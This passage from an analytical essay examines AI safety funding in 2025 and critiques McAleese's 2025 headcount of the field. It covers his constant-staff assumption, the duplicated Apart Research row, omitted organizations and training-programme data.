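Philanthropic funding clearly rose in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, published about $400 million in AI safety grants for that year, compared with the $63.6 million McAleese found for 2024. The 2025 figure is broader because it includes a fund for building the wider catastrophic risk field, but even half of it would be three times the 2024 figure. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, SFF gave 86 per cent of its $34 million to AI. That is about $29 million, more than double its 2024 amount. Funding from the LTFF, now called the Transformative AI Fund, fell, and Manifund lists only $1.2 million for it in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 are far higher, at about $1 billion for Coefficient Giving, $350 million for Longview and $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In *We're building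 grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) expected billions of dollars in new funding and thought the field had too few grantmakers to spend it well, especially on small projects.

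## Headcount from 2023 to 2025

Nobody seems to have published a full recount of the people working on AI safety in 2023 or 2024, so the figure of 400 from late 2022 stayed in use. In March 2024, when Vaipan asked for an update, McAleese applied his 28 per cent growth rate to the 400 for a year and a half:

400 × 1.28^1.5 ≈ 580

He suspected that academic work had grown faster than the new organizations and that the true number could be much higher. Two years later, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post on hiring in the field, still cited 400 as the latest high-quality estimate and called for a new one.

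McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, counts about 1,100 FTEs in the field, roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical. That is nearly three times his figure for 2022, although the main philanthropic funders gave no more in 2024 than in 2022. Part of the increase comes from a longer list of organizations. His figures for 2023 and 2024 are not based on counts from those years.

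### How McAleese made the new count

McAleese used web searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool from Google, to find organizations, and then visited their websites himself. He drew on much the same sources as in 2022 to make what he called an intuitive guess of each group's staff size. For large companies, he used their safety research agendas and publications.

McAleese's first version listed 620 technical FTEs at 68 active organizations and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45. A reader then noticed that Apart Research, which runs research sprints and fellowships, appeared twice in the technical table, once with 10 people and once with 40. McAleese replaced the two rows with a single row of 30, which lowered the active technical total to 604. He also raised the non-technical total to 500 people at 49 organizations, but the table in the post still lists the original 45 organizations.

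Exponential curves fitted to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025 rise by 21 per cent a year for FTEs and 24 per cent for organizations. A straight line fits the non-technical figures well, and McAleese describes this growth as about 30 per cent a year. But linear growth adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage rate falls as the field grows.

McAleese also tested his 2022 model, which had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. He called 620 the true value and put the error at 22 per cent, or about 20 per cent after the correction. The error doesn't show that the field grew faster than he had expected, because his 2022 table left out at least 18 technical groups that already existed. It named 21, while the new table lists 39 that existed in 2022, according to the dates it gives. He may have counted some of the missing groups' people under "Other".

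### The figures for 2021 to 2024

McAleese estimated how many people each organization had in 2025 and assumed that it had employed the same number every year since it was founded. He therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010, for example. In his 2022 model, he had instead assumed that each group grew steadily from its founding.

A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were working on existential risk from AI that year, compared with about 50 in the new series. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and said this was because he had assumed that each group's staff stayed constant. He thought it might be more realistic to assume that each group started with one person and grew evenly, though this would be wrong for groups that hire quickly and then level off.

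The table applies both rules to the corrected list. It drops groups in the year they closed, and the steady-growth column counts them at full size until then.

| Year | Technical, constant staff | Technical, steady growth | Non-technical, constant staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 264 | 106 | 253 |
| 2022 | 386 | 164 | 294 |
| 2023 | 522 | 248 | 382 |
| 2024 | 580 | 375 | 478 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | 489 |

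The two technical columns use the same staff numbers and founding dates, but growth almost stops after 2023 in one and speeds up in the other. A reader suggested that the flattening meant the field was following an S-curve. McAleese replied that it was only September and the list didn't yet include every group founded in 2025. The missing groups explain some of the flattening, but the constant-staff rule would flatten the curve even if the list were complete. If Anthropic hired ten safety researchers in 2025, the rule would add them to every year from 2021 and leave the growth in 2025 unchanged.

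For 2022 there is a direct check, because McAleese counted many of the same groups at the time.

| Group | Counted in 2022 | Used for 2022 in the new series |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | 40 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 30 |
| David Krueger's group | 7 | 15 |
| Apart Research | 4 | 30 |
| Alignment Research Center | 2 | 4 |
| CHAI | 25 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 15 |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10 |
| Total | 105 | 154 |

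The clearest error is the estimate for Apart. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese put its headcount at 4, with a range of 3 to 6 and high confidence. The new series lists 30 people there in the same year.

McAleese's summary avoids the problem by comparing 2025 with his old figure of 300 for 2022. Growth from 300 to 600 in three years is 26 per cent a year. Starting from the 386 in his new series gives only 16 per cent, and starting from the 197 people he counted at named groups in 2022 gives 45 per cent. There is a case for using 197, because the 2025 table has no "Other" row for independent researchers and students, but doing so counts every older group he had missed as growth.

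A commenter thought that the field was falling behind the companies building AI. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and the number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. Technical AI safety grew more slowly than OpenAI under either rule, increasing 2.3-fold between 2021 and 2025 with constant staff and 5.7-fold with steady growth, compared with tenfold at OpenAI. The number of papers would have increased fourfold over the same period, so whether the field grew more slowly than the number of papers depends on the rule.

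### Why the series can't show a bad year

Under the constant-staff rule, the total can fall only when an organization closes. If a company halved its safety team in 2023 and never rebuilt it, the series would show the smaller team in every year since the company was founded. The series lists 15 people at OpenAI in every year from 2016 to 2025, although OpenAI formed and disbanded its Superalignment team in that time. The rise from 386 to 522 in 2023 therefore can't show whether anyone lost a job because of that year's funding squeeze.

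The series also puts growth in the wrong year. It lists 50 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) in 2023, but the institute had a little over 30 in May 2024.

AI Watch could in principle do better, because it records when people start and leave positions. It lists 717 starts and 315 departures for 2022, and 534 and 210 for 2023. Starts fell by a quarter, which could mean less hiring, but departures fell by a third, which one wouldn't expect from a wave of layoffs. Neither change is reliable evidence, since most positions have no end date and the database may have been slower to record recent moves.

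### Other problems in the technical table

A CHAI researcher wrote that the table's figure of 10 for his group was a major undercount and put its technical staff at 18. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the table. Using 18 and 40 would raise the total from 604 to 622, nearly the same as before McAleese removed the duplicate.

Some other entries are harder to classify. Apart, MATS, Constellation, the London Initiative for AI Safety and PIBBSS have 83 people between them, 14 per cent of the technical total. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a forum post by a co-director of MATS, lists all five as field-building organizations, which mostly train, house or support researchers. If the 83 are permanent staff, many probably don't do research. If they include fellows and visitors, some may already be in the table under another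 group, as Thomas Kwa warned about MATS in 2022.

Another reader argued that the count was too low, because the estimate of technical researchers in 2016 had risen from fewer than 50 in the 2022 post to more than 100 in the new one. If McAleese keeps finding people who had been in the field for years, the reader reasoned, he could be missing enough people now that the true number is 50 to 100 per cent higher, or about 900 to 1,200.

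The earlier figures seem to have risen almost entirely because McAleese changed the rule, though he thought the organizations he had added also contributed. Under the steady-growth rule, the new list gives about 40 people for 2016, much the same as the old post. The revisions are therefore poor evidence for the reader's conclusion, though it may still be right.

### Groups founded and closed

Ten of the technical groups in the table were founded in 2023, and together they had 136 people by 2025. The UK institute had 50 of them, METR had 31 and Apollo Research had 19. McAleese classes these three as evaluations groups, and the table lists no one else in that category. The 15 groups founded in 2024 had 83 people, more than half of them at two interpretability groups, Goodfire and Transluce. Groups founded in 2025 had another 24, so organizations founded since the start of 2023 accounted for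 40 per cent of the technical total.

This helps explain how headcount could grow while philanthropic funding fell. The British government funded the UK institute, and a commenter on the founders' forum post complained that the large AI companies could also "consume tons of talent".

Some people at the new groups were already in the field. Apollo, for example, grew out of MATS, whose trainees McAleese had counted under "Other" in 2022. The table also lists ACS, with a start date of 2023 and 5 people. This is almost certainly the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, which he had already counted in 2022, with 2 people.

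McAleese lists three closures, all in 2024.

| Group closed in 2024 | Founded | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, technical research | 2000 | 10 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | 10 |
| NYU Alignment Research Group | 2022 | 5 |

MIRI now appears in the non-technical table, with 5 people doing advocacy from 2024. The table doesn't show where its other staff went, and some may now work for another group.

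Other groups probably closed too, since one that shut down in 2023 and took its website offline would be hard to find in 2025. Encultured AI, which had 2 people in the 2022 count, is missing from the new table and has no closure date.

A rough estimate that avoids the problems with the yearly series starts from the direct count of 277 in 2022 and applies only the changes that McAleese's two tables can support. Groups founded since then add 243 people, the eight groups compared above add 49, and closures remove 25. That gives about 540 technical people in 2025, or growth of 25 per cent a year. The estimate counts some people twice, such as Apollo's founders, but leaves out growth at older groups other than those eight.

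### The increase in non-technical staff

McAleese counted 86 non-technical people in 2022 and 489 in 2025, a rise of 403.

| Source of the change | People |
|---|---|
| Growth at the 12 groups listed in 2022 | +90 |
| 13 groups that existed by 2022 but weren't listed | +128 |
| 20 groups founded from 2023 to 2025 | +195 |
| "Other" row dropped | −10 |
| Total | +403 |

Almost a third of the rise comes from older groups that McAleese had not listed before. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which have 15 people each and work largely on how AI affects people today. His 2022 definition would have excluded most of that work.

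Of the 195 people at new groups, 85 work at three public bodies: 50 at the European AI Office, 25 at the UK institute and 10 at its American counterpart. These jobs didn't exist in 2022, so they are real growth, but how many of them belong in the count is debatable. The European AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI, also checks whether companies respect copyright and publish the required documents, so it may spend only part of its time on catastrophic risks.

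Growth at the 12 original groups looks more solid overall, though part of it is doubtful. The Centre for the Governance of AI grew from 10 people to 40 and Epoch AI from 4 to 20. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge went from 4 to 25, but someone who works there objected that the 25 covered a wide range of ethics and humanities research. He thought perhaps a quarter of it was relevant to risks from advanced AI, which would be about 6 people. He expected the same problem at other broad institutes, including Ada Lovelace. McAleese replied that he had tried to guess the relevant fraction at each organization and might have guessed too high.

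He also cites Google Scholar, where the number of researchers with the tag "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. People choose their own tags, and this one became more fashionable as governments took up the subject, so the actual number of researchers probably grew more slowly. But the tag gives some idea of how many people are missing. In 2022 about 8 of the 45 didn't work at a listed organization. If the share was the same in 2025, McAleese left out more than 50 such people when he dropped the "Other" row.

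### People outside the listed organizations

The CHAI researcher's main objection, which McAleese accepted, was that the count covers only people at AI safety organizations. The researcher acknowledged that the count includes some people who don't work on safety, but he expected it to leave out more people who do. He said that in his experience in academia, some researchers work almost entirely on AI safety without describing themselves that way or belonging to a safety organization.

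He also thought many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call their work AI safety. The technical table has only one research group in China, at Peking University. He wrote that whether to add "responsible AI" programmes at American universities would depend on the definition, and he asked McAleese to publish his criteria.

Asked a similar question about companies, McAleese replied that large numbers of staff who sometimes work on safety could add considerably to the effective total. He counts only full-time teams, which is easier to do from outside, but the count becomes less useful as companies spread safety work across other teams, as OpenAI said in 2024 that it would.

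McAleese's list also omits some safety organizations. One reader thought dozens were missing, and McAleese hadn't come across any of the examples the reader named. In November 2025, the co-director of MATS estimated that there were about 150 safety organizations. McAleese's two tables have 108 different entries, after removing six that appear in both. The median technical group in his list has 5 people, so 42 missing groups of that size would add about 210 people, or a fifth of his total headcount. A broader definition of who counts could require a larger correction.

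### Training programmes

Training programmes' records of applicants and graduates are a possible check on these estimates. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, applications from would-be mentors at MATS were growing 1.5-fold each year and applications from trainees even faster, while the number of researchers in the field grew only 1.25-fold. Growth of 1.25-fold a year would almost double the field in three years, which fits McAleese's rise from 300 to 600. This agreement isn't strong confirmation, because the post doesn't explain where the 1.25 figure comes from, and MATS had given McAleese data on organizations for his count.

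Competition for places at MATS grew much faster than the field did. The programme accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, so the number of applicants per place rose from about 3 to 23. Among the 2025 applicants who finished the process, about 7 per cent got in. MATS also accepted every mentor who applied in 2022, but only 27 per cent of those who applied for its winter 2026 programme.

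These figures show how many people wanted to enter the field, but some may have wanted a machine-learning job more than one in AI safety. One critic of MATS claimed that half of its recent participants couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. MATS's co-director thought this was wrong but agreed that participants now spent more time on experiments and less on strategy. This disagreement affects how many MATS graduates belong in a headcount that includes only people trying to reduce existential risk.

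*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projected that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety. If 2,000 fellows did so at the same rate, they would add 1,600 people in one year and more than double the size of the field.

That is very unlikely. According to the post, programmes as a whole probably did no better than 80 per cent, and it gives reasons to expect less, particularly from short or remote ones. Some people also attend more than one programme and are counted as fellows more than once, and others leave the field after their first job.

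There may also be too few jobs for trainees. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. They described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior staff. Organizations therefore hired people who needed little supervision and turned away many promising beginners, even when they could afford to pay them. The interviewees also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, as AI systems took over more of the routine work. The number of trainees can therefore grow much faster than the number of researchers.

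Publications are an even less direct check. The study of alignment preprints and Alignment Forum posts that McAleese cites found fewer than 20 new items in 2017 and over 400 in 2022, at least a twentyfold increase. At 28 per cent a year, the number of technical researchers would have grown by a factor of less than 3.5 over the same period. Part of the difference comes from the forum, whose records begin in late 2018 and whose posts increased faster than the preprints. A similar count for 2023 to 2025 would show how much people were writing, but counting researchers would require listing the authors and excluding their other work.

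80,000 Hours has also published newer figures, without explaining how it worked them out. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at "probably around 1,000", about two-thirds more than McAleese's technical total. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives "a few thousand" for everyone focused on the most important challenges from AI, including the risk that someone uses AI to seize power. Neither page gives a range or a list of organizations, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from a wider definition and how much from people McAleese missed.
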